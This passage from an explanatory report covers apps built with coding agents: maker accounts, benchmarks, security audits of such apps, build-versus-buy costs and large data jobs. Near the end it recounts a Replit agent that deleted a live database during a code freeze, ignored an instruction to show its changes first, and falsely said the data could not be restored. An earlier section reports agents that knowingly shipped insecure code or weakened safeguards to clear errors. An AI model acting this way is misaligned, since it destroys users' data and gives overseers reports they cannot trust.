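Neither route gives complete control. Sloan's family app still depends on Apple to distribute it and on Amazon to store its photos. Scheinfeldt cites a similar worry from the writer Ian Bogost, who has made a dozen or more personal programs but thinks the big platforms still decide what those programs are allowed to do.

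### What makers say about the work

Stephen Radochia, a technology journalist, says he could study for 100 years and never write a line of Python. In *I vibe-coded a Pebble Time 2 app*, Radochia (2026) describes recreating a Microsoft service from the 2000s that sent news, weather and sports scores to watches. He used ChatGPT to improve his instructions and Codex to write the program, both on a $20 monthly subscription. Codex looked up the original fonts and layouts, and after a few prompts it produced a version that looked right on a simulated watch.

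Getting the right data into the app took much longer. Share prices did not refresh properly, and scores did not appear on the day of the game. Radochia needed several prompts to fix each problem, and sometimes had to stop the AI when it got stuck in a loop. The app took "hours and hours of work", and he had used it for only a few days when he wrote about it. Another non-programmer, Mike Masnick, had earlier made a task manager "with zero coding skills", as he describes in Techdirt's *How I Built A Task Management Tool For Almost Nothing* (2025).

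Thelin, a professional developer, spent about six hours building a fitness tracker, most of it over two evenings and the rest after a week of use. He knew nothing about React, the library the agent used for the screens, but knew enough about software to have opinions on the results. This knowledge probably saved him time, though his app also differed from Radochia's. He disliked waiting 30 seconds for each small change and recommends giving the agent large tasks. He also points out that developers lose a way of learning when they no longer get stuck.

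Blake gave agents a month of day-to-day work on DungeonHost, a side project he had already built several times. It has a public website, so it may be closer to a product than personal software. For most tasks, Codex with GPT-6 Astra planned and reviewed the work, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code. Blake read every change before it went into the main version.

The agents did well on chores that Blake had been putting off, such as updating libraries and writing tests. They also redesigned the whole interface, a kind of work he is not good at. Fewer bugs reached him once Claude and Codex reviewed each other's work. But the agents kept adding options and helper functions that each seemed reasonable but together made the program heavier, so he began writing "keep this as small as possible" in nearly every task. After just over a month, the new version had many new features and lacked only one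 real feature of the old version. Blake did not measure the time he saved, but he thinks he spent far less time on reviews and corrections than before.

Some people now run teams of agents at home. In *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, Zehentleitner (2026) describes using seven to build a system called lasteverLM. Each agent had its own area, such as user accounts or the user interface, and a head agent coordinated them. The project took 78 hours. He worked for 20 to 24 of those, or about one hour in every three or four, so the agents were far from unattended. Together they may have put in as many as 546 agent-hours.

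In *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, Corwin (2026) describes a similar change over a year of work on SeaCat, a game he compares to the pirate game *Sea of Thieves*. In late 2025 he spent an hour a night trying to get one feature out of Claude Code. By November 2026, agents on several computers were working around the clock and he was accepting about eight pull requests a day. He now spends the hour playing the game to see whether it's any good. Corwin doesn't give the size of those pull requests, so their number is only weak evidence of how fast the game is improving.

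Anthropic's course recommends starting with two or three sessions at once, because the practical limit is how much work one person can review. Claude Code also has a feature called "agent teams", in which one session assigns work to the others. It is off by default and has known problems with resuming and coordinating work.

Reviewing a game means checking whether it is fun as well as looking for bugs. *Battle Drones* (Willison, 2026) describes a browser strategy game that went through 12 major versions and 321 commits. The breakthrough came when Willison told Claude to "Make it a LOT more fun", and it did. Claude needed no detailed instructions for that step, but a person had to notice that the earlier versions were dull.

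### Vibe Code Bench

First-hand accounts leave out most of the apps that failed, but a benchmark counts failures. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) has 100 short descriptions of web apps, written in the language of someone who does not program. Twenty-four are for personal use, such as a habit tracker, 45 are apps that a person starting a business might make, and 31 are internal company tools. Half of the 100 descriptions form the official test.

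For each description, an agent in the OpenHands harness has up to five hours to build the app. It has a command line, a browser, and ready-to-use services for a database, sign-in, test payments and email. A second agent then clicks through the finished app in a browser, following written tests. For example, a test for a social network might be to create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out.

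A test passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. An app's score is the percentage of its tests that pass, and a model's score is the average over all 50 apps.

The best model in the March paper, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.8%. In October, Malo and colleagues selected nine recent models from *Vibe Code Bench*, the leaderboard kept by Vals AI, which runs the test. Those models scored between 86.2% and 92.4%. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 93.8% on the leaderboard.

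A score of 92% is the average share of tests that each app passed, so the share of apps that work fully may be lower. If 46 of the 50 apps passed every test and the other four passed none, the average would be 92%. It would also be about 92% if every app failed one test in twelve, but then no app would be fully correct. Even an app that passes every test can have faults, because a test with ten steps still passes if one step fails.

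In the March results, the top five models averaged about 56%, but only 8.8% of their apps passed every test, and 12.8% passed none. GPT-5.2 scored 53.5%, with six perfect apps out of 50. The share of perfect apps must have risen a great deal since then, because a model that scores above 90% fails few tests. But Vals AI says no model consistently produces apps that pass every test.

ViBench directly measures how many tasks a model gets completely right. On the first try, Claude Opus 4.6 got 46% and GPT-5.2 got 42%. Both scores are much higher than the 8.8% for a similar generation of models on the other benchmark, probably because the two use different apps and tests. Some ViBench tasks also ask for a new feature in an existing app, which is easier than building an app from scratch.

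Small gaps between the leading models' scores on Vibe Code Bench mean little, because the testing agent and human testers sometimes disagree. When Tran and colleagues had people repeat some of the tests by hand, the people agreed with the agent on about 86% of steps and with each other on 89% to 94%.

Personal apps were easier than the rest. In March, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77% on them, 63% on apps for new businesses and 49% on company tools. It scored 71% on apps that needed neither email nor payments and 30% on those that needed both. The couple's inventory needs neither, but its two accounts make it harder than most of the benchmark's personal apps, which usually have no sign-in.

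Missing features caused 47% of the failed tests in apps that started successfully. Another 20% involved signing up, logging in or getting the right role. In 15%, the app blocked something it should have allowed, often because of faulty database rules. Vals AI also found that weaker models often got stuck connecting the app to its database.

Across the 16 models in the March paper, those that used the browser more to test their own apps tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. GPT-5.2 used the browser about 26 times per app and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex used it about nine times and scored 37.9%. Testing probably helps, but better models may also tend to test more.

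Building an app has become cheap. Fable 5.2 averaged 41 minutes and $22 per app. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 87.7% and averaged 16 minutes and 58 cents per app. The harness also affects both score and cost. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% at $27 per app in OpenHands, and 77.5% at $7 in Claude Code. The model's fee is small compared with the time people spend making a personal app, which was six hours for Thelin and "hours and hours" for Radochia.

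The benchmark leaves out much of what the couple would have to do. Its secret keys are already in place, and nobody has to choose a host, make backups or change the app a month later. It also does not measure security, visual design or code quality.

### How many people do this

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports that millions of people use tools such as Claude Code and Lovable, but many of them are professional developers who use them at work. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, which Malo and colleagues cite, 13,338 respondents who build software in-house said what they make. The most common answers were small scripts (77%) and internal tools for their team (63%).

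Malo and colleagues counted 16.46 million public GitHub commits in September 2026 that credited an AI tool, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Of these, 87% credited Claude Code. The total is uncertain because the count may include duplicate copies of the same project.

In a poll in Grush's article, 52% of 128 voters said they had made a custom app with AI and found it very useful, and 34% said they had not tried but were interested. The article was about making such an app, so its readers are not typical.

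All these figures are poor measures of personal software. GitHub's public counts include professional work and miss private projects such as Sloan's family app, whose code he had not published when he wrote about it.

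## Security, upkeep and the choice between building and buying

The couple's inventory app from the previous section may hold photos of everything valuable in their home. Once they depend on it, it has to keep strangers out and go on working for years.

### A database that anyone can read

In many web apps, the page in the visitor's browser sends requests directly to an online database service such as Supabase. Each request includes a public key that identifies the app. Anyone can copy this key from the page, but that does no harm if the database enforces access rules for each record, which is called **row-level security**. The inventory needs a rule that lets signed-in users read an item only if they belong to the household that owns it.

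If the agent never writes that rule, the app still looks right, because its page requests only the signed-in person's items. But a stranger can bypass the page, use the copied key to request all items from the database, and get every household's list. The test suggested earlier, signing in with a third account, would miss this if the couple looked only at the app's screens. They or their agent would have to send the request directly to the database and check that it rejects it.

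*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* cites an official 2025 vulnerability record for sites made with the app builder Lovable. According to the record, weak row-level rules let attackers read users' data without signing in, a flaw with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

### How common security flaws are

An early study, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), ran one automatic scanner on seven new products of 500 to 6,000 lines each. It found secret keys written into the code, missing sign-in checks, and flaws that could let a visitor run commands on the server. Seven products are too few to estimate how common these problems are.

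*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* used a much larger sample. The team searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project. They kept projects in which AI had made the first commit and accounted for at least 90% of both the commits and the code. Of the 9,041 apps that remained, 984 were publicly accessible web apps, and the team picked 200 of these at random.

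Two coding agents audited each app twice, using different security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports. The team merged duplicates and had another agent test whether an attacker could exploit each flaw. Two of the researchers then checked the remaining 1,287 reports by hand and accepted 1,186.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the median among those was six. The researchers rated 66% of the flaws critical or high in severity. Three kinds were especially common:

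- Broken access control, in 64% of apps, lets people reach data or functions that they should not. The missing database rule is an example.
- Injection, in 54%, means that the app treats text from a visitor as code.
- Authentication failures, in 52%, are missing or weak checks of who the user is.

Small apps had fewer flaws than large ones, but almost four times as many per line. Apps with up to 5,000 lines had about two flaws on average, and those with more than 20,000 lines had about twelve.

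The audit probably missed little, since two outside researchers examined 20 of the apps and found no flaws it had missed. But the team did not audit comparable apps written by people, so the results do not show that agents write less secure software than people do. The sample also contains only open-source projects. How much a flaw matters depends on what the app stores. One app in the study exposed a healthcare provider's customer records, but the same mistake would do less harm in an app that stores recipes.

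### Where the flaws come from

Fifty-five percent of the flaws came from breaking a security rule that nobody had stated, such as checking a visitor's input before using it. Users ask for features, and the features work without these rules, so nothing draws attention to the fact that a rule is missing.

Another 15% came from designs meant only for a demonstration, and 8% from fixes that removed an error by weakening a safeguard. In 9% of cases, the agent had added a protection in one place but not in others. One agent wrote a key check for a new part of an app but left 11 older entry points open. A further 4% came from unfinished work, such as an app that let people sign in without checking their password because the check was still a to-do note in the code.

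Users also contributed to security failures. One agent wrote a script to save database backups in the project folder, assuming that the user would keep them out of version control. The user published the backups on GitHub, including people's email addresses and scrambled passwords.

To find out what helps, the team took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature. They tried eight set-ups three times each on every flaw, for 1,680 runs. The basic set-up was a short request to GPT-5.6-Terra, and each of the others changed one thing.

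| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
| --- | --- |
| Request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Security instructions added to the harness | 11.9% |
| Request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request that the agent review its changes | 23.8% |
| Basic set-up | 25.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

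Simply asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate. Detailed technical instructions made things worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less judgment. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back, the agent had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment.

These percentages apply to flaws that agents had already produced once, so they are not the chance that a new feature will be insecure. The team checked each run only for the original flaw, and the models tested are older than GPT-6. Since no set-up removed every flaw, the study advises treating such apps as prototypes and not exposing them casually to real users.

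### Who repairs the app

Suppose the couple's inventory app emails them a weekly summary through an online service, and the service retires the version of its interface that the app uses. If they had bought the app, the vendor's engineers would update it once for all their customers. The couple have no vendor, and their hosting company keeps the server running but doesn't repair their code.

The couple first have to notice that the emails have stopped. An agent can then read the error message and the service's new documentation, change the code and run the tests, perhaps within minutes. The couple still have to start the agent, pay for it, check the result and put the new version online. If a colleague had made the app for a team and then left, someone would first have to find the code and the passwords.

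An app keeps working after someone finds a security hole in an old library it uses, so its owner has no reason to check for an update. In the 2026 audit, 28% of the apps had flaws in the category that covers outside components, and agents often left such updates to users who did not know about them.

Companies have the same problem on a larger scale. CFO Brew's *Senior leaders embrace vibe coding* reports on a survey of 534 senior decision-makers in the United States, almost all from organisations that had invested in AI. Of the respondents, 91% called it "critical" for organisations to develop their own software with AI, and 72% said theirs faced challenges with software built this way. One challenge was shadow IT, software that staff use without the IT department's knowledge. Malo and colleagues give the example of Lucid, a software company where a product team looked at commercial tools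 for researching customer accounts and then built its own, called Archie. In its own account, Lucid mentions usage costs, code review, security work and uncertainty about maintenance.

### Code complexity after a team adopts an agent

Repairs take longer when code is hard to follow. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not, and compared how the two groups changed over time. This comparison removes the effect of trends common to both groups, such as a general fall in activity.

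The adopters wrote three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Two measures of code quality worsened and did not recover. Warnings from a program that inspects code for likely problems rose by 30%, and code complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%.

Much of this increase came from the projects getting bigger. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found no significant effect on warnings and a 9% rise in complexity. They also found that more complex projects later grew more slowly. But complexity would have had to rise roughly threefold to cancel the early gain in speed, so it can't fully explain why that gain faded. Some developers had probably also stopped using Cursor.

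Cursor's agent mode became the default only in February 2025, so most of this evidence is about people working closely with early tools. The researchers identified adopters by a settings file, which doesn't show how much they used the agent, and some projects in the comparison group probably used other AI tools. Today's agents may write cleaner code, but Snorkel AI's tests from late 2026, described earlier, suggest that they have trouble keeping a program correct as it grows.

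### What building and buying cost

A vendor can spread the cost of writing and maintaining a program over thousands of customers, while a customer who builds their own pays all of it. But that customer has to build only the functions they use, so a shop that crops photos and removes backgrounds doesn't have to reproduce the rest of Photoshop.

Malo and colleagues list the costs that a fair comparison should include over a chosen number of months:

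*C*<sub>buy</sub> = Σ*p* + *I* + *A* + *S*

*C*<sub>build</sub> = *B* + *V* + *M* + Σ(*h* + *m*) + *λF*

Σ means the sum of the monthly amounts. The table explains each term with an invented example, in which a team of 20 needs a tool for booking shared equipment and plans to use it for three years. The team's staff time costs $70 an hour.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
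| *p* | Price | $15 a month for each of 20 people | $10,800 |
| *I* | Integration with other systems | Connecting the tool to calendars and staff accounts | $1,500 |
| *A* | Administration | Managing users and invoices | $900 |
| *S* | Being locked in to the vendor | Getting the data out later | $800 |
| | **Total for buying** | | **$14,000** |
| *B* | Building | Agent fees and about 20 hours of staff time | $1,500 |
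| *V* | Verifying | 20 hours of testing and security checks | $1,400 |
| *M* | Migration | 10 hours of moving old records | $700 |
| *h* | Hosting, and any AI the tool uses when it runs | $40 a month | $1,440 |
| *m* | Maintenance | Two hours a month | $5,040 |
| *λF* | Expected cost of failure | A 5% chance of a data leak costing $20,000 | $1,000 |
| | **Total for building** | | **$11,080** |

Building costs less at first. The team spends $3,600 before its own tool is ready, while a bought tool costs $5,100 at the start if the vendor charges a year in advance. Building is also cheaper over three years if maintenance takes less than about 3.2 hours a month, the point at which the two options cost the same. At four hours a month instead of two, the total cost of building rises to $16,120, which is more than the cost of buying.

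The choice between building and buying also depends on security. If the chance of a leak is 20% instead of 5%, the expected cost of failure rises to $4,000, and building stops being cheaper than buying once maintenance reaches just under two hours a month.

Better agents reduce the building cost *B* most directly. In this example, even free programming would cut the three-year total cost by only 14%. A large saving would require agents to also do more of the testing and upkeep, and Malo and colleagues leave open whether agents will do so. Their equations define what to measure but contain no estimates.

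Malo and colleagues also add a term, Δ, to the building side for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust. This term can favour building, as when Sloan values control over his family's messaging app, or buying, as when a hospital values a vendor that takes legal responsibility. They expect narrow tools, such as screen recorders and programs that merge PDF files, to become worth building before large or regulated systems do.

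### Whether people are replacing software they used to buy

The most direct evidence is a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). In it, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one program or feature because its own staff could make the same thing with coding agents. The share was 41% in technology companies and 17% in the public sector. McKinsey asked only people whose organisations already used AI regularly, so the share across all organisations is probably lower. The figure also counts a company that skipped one small feature the same as one that dropped a major product. McKinsey did not ask how much money was involved or whether the replacement worked.

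In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 18.6% of respondents who build software in-house said they were replacing paid vendors, compared with 32% in the other survey. The Stack Overflow respondents were developers who chose to take part, and nobody checked whether they had cancelled anything. The difference between the two figures isn't evidence of a trend, because the other survey asked about organisations' decisions and Stack Overflow asked about what developers build.

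National spending figures show no shift towards building. Malo and colleagues calculate from official US data that packaged software rose from 46.3% of private software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But the statistics measure in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the figure stays the same if agents let the same staff build twice as much. The packaged share can also rise because vendors raise prices, and the data end before the strongest agents appeared.

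Installation counts are similarly mixed. Postman is a commercial tool for testing connections between programs, and Bruno is a free alternative. On Homebrew, a service for installing programs on Macs, yearly installs of Postman more than doubled from 2019 to 2026, while Bruno's grew from almost nothing to 54% of Postman's. Both grew, so Bruno did not simply take Postman's users. The counts also do not show how many people paid for Postman, or whether agents helped to build Bruno, which is older than ChatGPT.

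Public app stores show many more new programs, but not more use of them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google's app store, which had been shrinking for years, recovered a little.

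They then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were flat or falling in all three stores. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The same study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found a similar gap between writing code and delivering it. Developers who had adopted code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues think that the steps people still do, such as reviewing and testing, limit the gain in releases.

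The new apps may get little use because many are poor, or because good ones are hard to find among so many. The data cannot separate these explanations. Three months is also a short time for an app to attract users. The study leaves out companies' internal software, where companies would most likely start replacing products they buy. Downloads also don't measure the success of personal software such as Sloan's messaging app, which needs only its four users.

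## Large data jobs run by agents

People also give agents data they already have, such as a company's old database or a family's 40,000 photos. A **data job** applies one operation to a large body of records or files. Common kinds include:

- moving a database to a new system, along with any code stored in it
- cleaning records and merging those that describe the same person or thing
- classifying documents, or extracting facts from them, such as the revenue in every annual report
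- sorting a personal archive of files, photos or mail

Large data jobs take a long time mostly because they repeat the same work on many records, so many workers can share it. Each record is usually easy to process, but nobody will look at most of the results, so the job needs other ways to find mistakes and recover from them.

### Writing a program or reading every item

An agent can look at a few examples and write a program that processes the rest, or a model can read every item. A program can sort photos by year using the date the camera stored in each file, but a model has to look at the pictures to find the ones of receipts.

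*Language Models Enable Simple Systems for Generating Structured Views* (Arora, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared having a model read each document directly with having it write programs to extract the values. The 16 test collections included film websites and reviews of medical devices. The programs were far cheaper, but many were very poor, and they scored 13.8 points lower on a 100-point scale that penalizes both wrong and missing values. The team then had the model write many programs for each value and combined their answers, giving more weight to those that seemed reliable. This scored 10.1 points higher than direct reading, and for 10,000 documents it cut the amount the model had to read by a factor of 110.

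A program still does poorly when the text doesn't state the answer directly. *Scout* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches annual reports for "material weakness", a term for serious faults in a company's financial controls. The phrase can appear in a report even when no such faults were found.

Their system, Scout, combines the two designs. An agent studies a few sample documents and writes many search rules, each of which returns a short passage. From these, Scout keeps a set that is cheap to run and still finds the answers in the samples. For each new document, a cheap model checks whether the passage contains enough information, and Scout tries more rules if it doesn't. A stronger model then reads the passage and answers the question.

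| Method | Average accuracy | Cost per document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent reads each full document | 89.5% | $0.32 |
| An agent writes search rules without Scout's method, and a model reads the passages | 73.9% | $0.016 |
| Scout | 89.8% | $0.0047 |

The figures cover six collections of 100 to 294 documents, including court opinions, drug labels and hurricane reports. Scout saves money because the documents in each collection resemble each other, so it would help less with a varied set of letters. The savings can be large for big collections, since Lin and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5.5 read a million long financial reports in full would cost about $275,000.

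Some documents are difficult even for an agent that reads everything. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 generated documents, made hard on purpose with charts, diagrams and unusual definitions. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, extracted every value correctly from 61 of them, at 41.2 cents a page. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose own product got 56 right at 36.6 cents a page. An average document has more than 1,400 values, and one wrong value is enough to fail it. Many tools already score above 95% on older tests with easier documents.

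The two designs also produce different kinds of mistakes. A faulty program makes the same mistake on every record of the same type, so finding one example can lead to all the others, and rerunning the corrected program costs almost nothing. A model's mistakes can be scattered, so finding and fixing one is little help in finding the next.

### One million records

Suppose a company wants to sort a million customer messages by topic, and a model needs two seconds for each. *OCR or Not?* (2026) estimates 1.4 to 7 seconds per document page for a range of older models, so this speed is realistic. Processing the messages one at a time would take about 23 days. Processing twenty at a time would take about 28 hours.

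Twenty workers at that speed would send 600 requests a minute, which the model's provider may not allow. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the data company Snowflake, which limited one model to 200 requests a minute. The job would take about three and a half days under that limit, however many workers it had.

Putting several messages in each request reduces token costs and the number of requests. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) tested this on tweets. With 100 tweets per request, token costs fell by more than 80%, and six of eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Some models did worse with 250 or more. At 100 per request, the million messages would need 10,000 requests. The limit would allow that many in 50 minutes, although each request would take longer than two seconds.

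Simple jobs may not need a large model. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared large and small models on tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. A million classifications cost $463 to $2,702 with large language models, and $7 to $11 with small models trained for the task. An agent can write the training program, but needs correctly labelled messages to start with.

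### How the job survives a crash

During a 28-hour run, a connection may drop, a server may restart, or the agent's own session may end. The job should therefore be a separate program that the agent writes, starts and checks on. The agent then reads only short progress reports, so the messages never have to fit into its context window.

The program could divide the million messages into 1,000 batches of 1,000. When a worker finishes a batch, the program saves the results and then records a **checkpoint**, a note on disk that the batch is done. After a crash, the program skips the finished batches, so each worker loses at most about 33 minutes of work.

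The program can also crash after saving a batch's results but before recording the checkpoint. It will then redo the batch, so its operations must be **idempotent**, meaning that repeating them changes nothing. Setting the topic of message 4,512 to "refunds" is idempotent, but adding one to the number of refund messages is not, because a second run counts the same message twice.

The program also needs rules for failed requests. If the provider rejects a request because the program has sent too many, the program should wait before trying again, and wait longer after each further rejection. If the model returns an answer in the wrong format, the program can send back the error message and ask for a correction. *Predicting Scale-Up of Metal-Organic Framework Syntheses with Large Language Models* (2026) used this correction method when extracting laboratory procedures from chemistry papers.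 About 8–10% of the papers needed it, and afterwards more than 99% produced a usable record. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a record in the right format can still contain the wrong temperature. The system also stored finished results to avoid paying to process the same paper twice.

A message that keeps failing should go on a separate list so it doesn't hold up the others. The log should record the model, the instructions and the result for every message. If someone later finds that one version of the instructions caused mistakes, the agent can reprocess only the affected messages.

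The last step is **reconciliation**, which compares what went in with what came out. If a million messages went in, the program might report 987,400 sorted, 12,000 duplicates and 600 failures, which add up to a million. If the total is 999,000, a batch may be missing. Matching counts don't prove that the contents are right, so a job that moves payments should also compare the total amounts, perhaps for each month and currency.

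### How many errors a sample can find

If the model is right 99.9% of the time, it will assign the wrong topic to about 1,000 of the million messages. Checking every message would defeat the purpose of using the model, so people check a random sample.

Suppose someone checks 3,000 messages and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the checker can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 0.1%. In a set of a million messages, up to about 1,000 could still be wrong. In general, finding no errors in *n* items gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

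At one minute per message, this check takes 50 hours. It also measures only the overall error rate, so it can miss mistakes concentrated in a small group. If all 500 messages from one old web form are wrong, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 22% chance of containing none of them. Checking a few extra messages from every source takes little extra time and can reveal such groups.

### Moving a database

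A migration has to move the records and translate any code stored in the database. Oracle and PostgreSQL, for example, both use the query language SQL but with different features, so translated code can look right and still behave differently from the original.

Moving just the records can go very well. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) describes using coding agents to help move 21 databases from tables into a document store, which keeps related information together in one record. The paper reports no data loss and credits a design based on how people would look things up afterwards.

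Checking translated code is harder. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes an Oracle-to-PostgreSQL migration by an agent that combined fixed rules with a language model. The migration took 54.9 minutes with 20 workers and about 10 million tokens. Of the agent's translations, 91.9% passed the team's checks, compared with 90.5% for the model alone and 14.2% for the rules alone. But most translations went through only static checks, which inspect code without running it. PostgreSQL installed or ran just 284 of the agent's translations, partly because other pieces they depended on were missing.

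*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) compared several systems built on language models with a simple program that copied the most similar translation from a set of earlier examples. The simple program did best. Database code is repetitive, which probably helped. Before paying for an agent to do a migration, it is worth trying a cheap method like this. It is also worth being wary of tests where copying earns a high score.

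None of these projects is as large as Asana's two-week rewrite of its tests.

### Benchmarks of data pipelines

Many companies run a **data pipeline** every night. This program collects new data, loads it into a central database and reshapes it for reports. ELT-Bench tests agents on building 100 complete pipelines. Spider 2.0, an earlier benchmark, tests a narrower skill, writing SQL queries for business databases.

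In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) repeated the ELT-Bench test with a newer model in the same harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had loaded the data correctly in 37% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 96%. The share of correct final tables rose from 1% to 22.66%. The whole run took 2 days and 7 hours and cost $343, or about 33 minutes and $3.43 per pipeline.

The team suspected that flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. It assigned a separate Claude Opus 4.5 agent to each of 81 failed tasks, which together had 660 columns that did not match the expected answer. For each column, the agent tried different queries to reproduce the expected values exactly. The agents succeeded for 630 columns. A data engineer then read every report from the agents.

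Flaws in the benchmark caused about a third of the mismatches. Some answers differed from the expected values only in format, and some of the expected values were wrong. After corrections, the same model's score rose to 32.51%. The audit was also a data job, and it was well checked because the agents tested their explanations against the data and a person reviewed all of them. Newer models probably score higher.

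A pipeline that works once may fail the next night because records can arrive late, out of order or twice, and the pipeline may have to run again after a crash. In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) examined seven benchmarks, including ELT-Bench, in which agents build pipelines or similar programs, and found that all seven run the agent's program only once.

ArrivalBench has 40 tasks, in each of which an agent writes a pipeline and gets up to three attempts to pass an ordinary test on clean data. The benchmark then delivers the same records in awkward ways and compares the final table with one calculated from the complete data. It counts a wrong table separately from a crash, because people notice a crash at once but may not find a wrong revenue figure for months.

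| Model | Passed the single test | Of those, silently wrong under other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 48.2% |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% |

One pipeline checked whether each sale was already in the stored history, but not whether the same sale appeared twice in the new batch. It reported revenue of 675 instead of 425, which is 59% too high, and gave no error message. Kothari was partly responsible, because the instructions for that version of the test mentioned only sales already in the history.

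A one-paragraph warning that data might arrive late, twice or out of order reduced the silent failures of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 to zero. By the rule of three, zero failures in 40 tasks is still consistent with a true rate of up to 7.5%. The same warning cut Sonnet 5's silent failures to 10.5%, but its crashes rose from 9% to 37%. Crashes are easier to notice, so this is an improvement, though a smaller one than the drop in silent failures suggests.

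People make these mistakes too. Four data engineers tried five of the tasks with the same instructions, and 57% of their pipelines that passed the single test were silently wrong. The engineers were few, unpaid and had no feedback from the test, so the figure doesn't show whether engineers or agents are better. Running a new pipeline twice on the same data is an easy first check.

### PARC and simulations that run for days

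Scientific computing jobs can also take days, and a mistake at the start can waste all that time. *PARC* (Orimo, Kurata and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for such work, built at the Japanese company Preferred Networks using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like Anthropic's three-agent harness, PARC separates planning, doing the work and checking it. A person approves the plan before work starts. If PARC finds a problem it can't fix, it stops, and the user can change the plan and resume from that point.

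In one project, PARC repeated a published study of how boron and nitrogen affect the structure of a chromium-nickel alloy. This took 35 simulations of about 16 to 43 hours each. One after another, they would have taken 23 to 63 days, but PARC ran them in parallel. It started with short trial runs and checked its settings. Before starting the long runs, it also found and fixed an error in how its code measured distances between atoms when the simulated box was tilted.

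Like the published study, PARC found that boron disturbed the alloy's structure while nitrogen left it almost intact. But experts reviewing the work found two errors that PARC's own checks had missed. PARC had left out part of one instruction about how atoms should move, and it had not let the simulation box change shape when it should have.

PARC's checks were more useful in a study of a battery material. They flagged the first results as statistically weak, so PARC went back several tasks and reran the simulations under stricter conditions. It calculated an energy barrier of 0.23 electronvolts for lithium ions to move, compared with about 0.18 in the original study. The team considers this close enough, given the random choices involved.

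A third project failed. PARC had to reproduce a study of zirconia, a ceramic, from little more than the published paper. It ran the simulations but miscalculated how far atoms had moved if they crossed the edge of the simulated box. The team analysed the saved output themselves, without repeating the simulations, and got results broadly like the original.

These projects took one to several days, including the time the simulations were running.

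### When agents delete live data

Agents make fewer harmful mistakes than they used to. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) gave newer models a set of office tasks from 2024. GPT-4 had completed 43% of them and taken an unintended harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26%. Claude Fable 5 completed 98% and caused harm in 1.9%. Even at the lower rate, an agent doing 1,000 such tasks would cause harm in about 19, and some of the damage would be permanent.

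In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out the app builder Replit when its agent deleted his live database. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software (AI Incident Database). The agent also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes first (SFist, 2025). It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. NDTV quotes him saying that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

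**DataTalks.Club, February 2026.** Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses, describes a more complicated accident in his newsletter (alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*). He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services according to a "state file", its list of what exists. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of his existing services and began creating duplicates of them.

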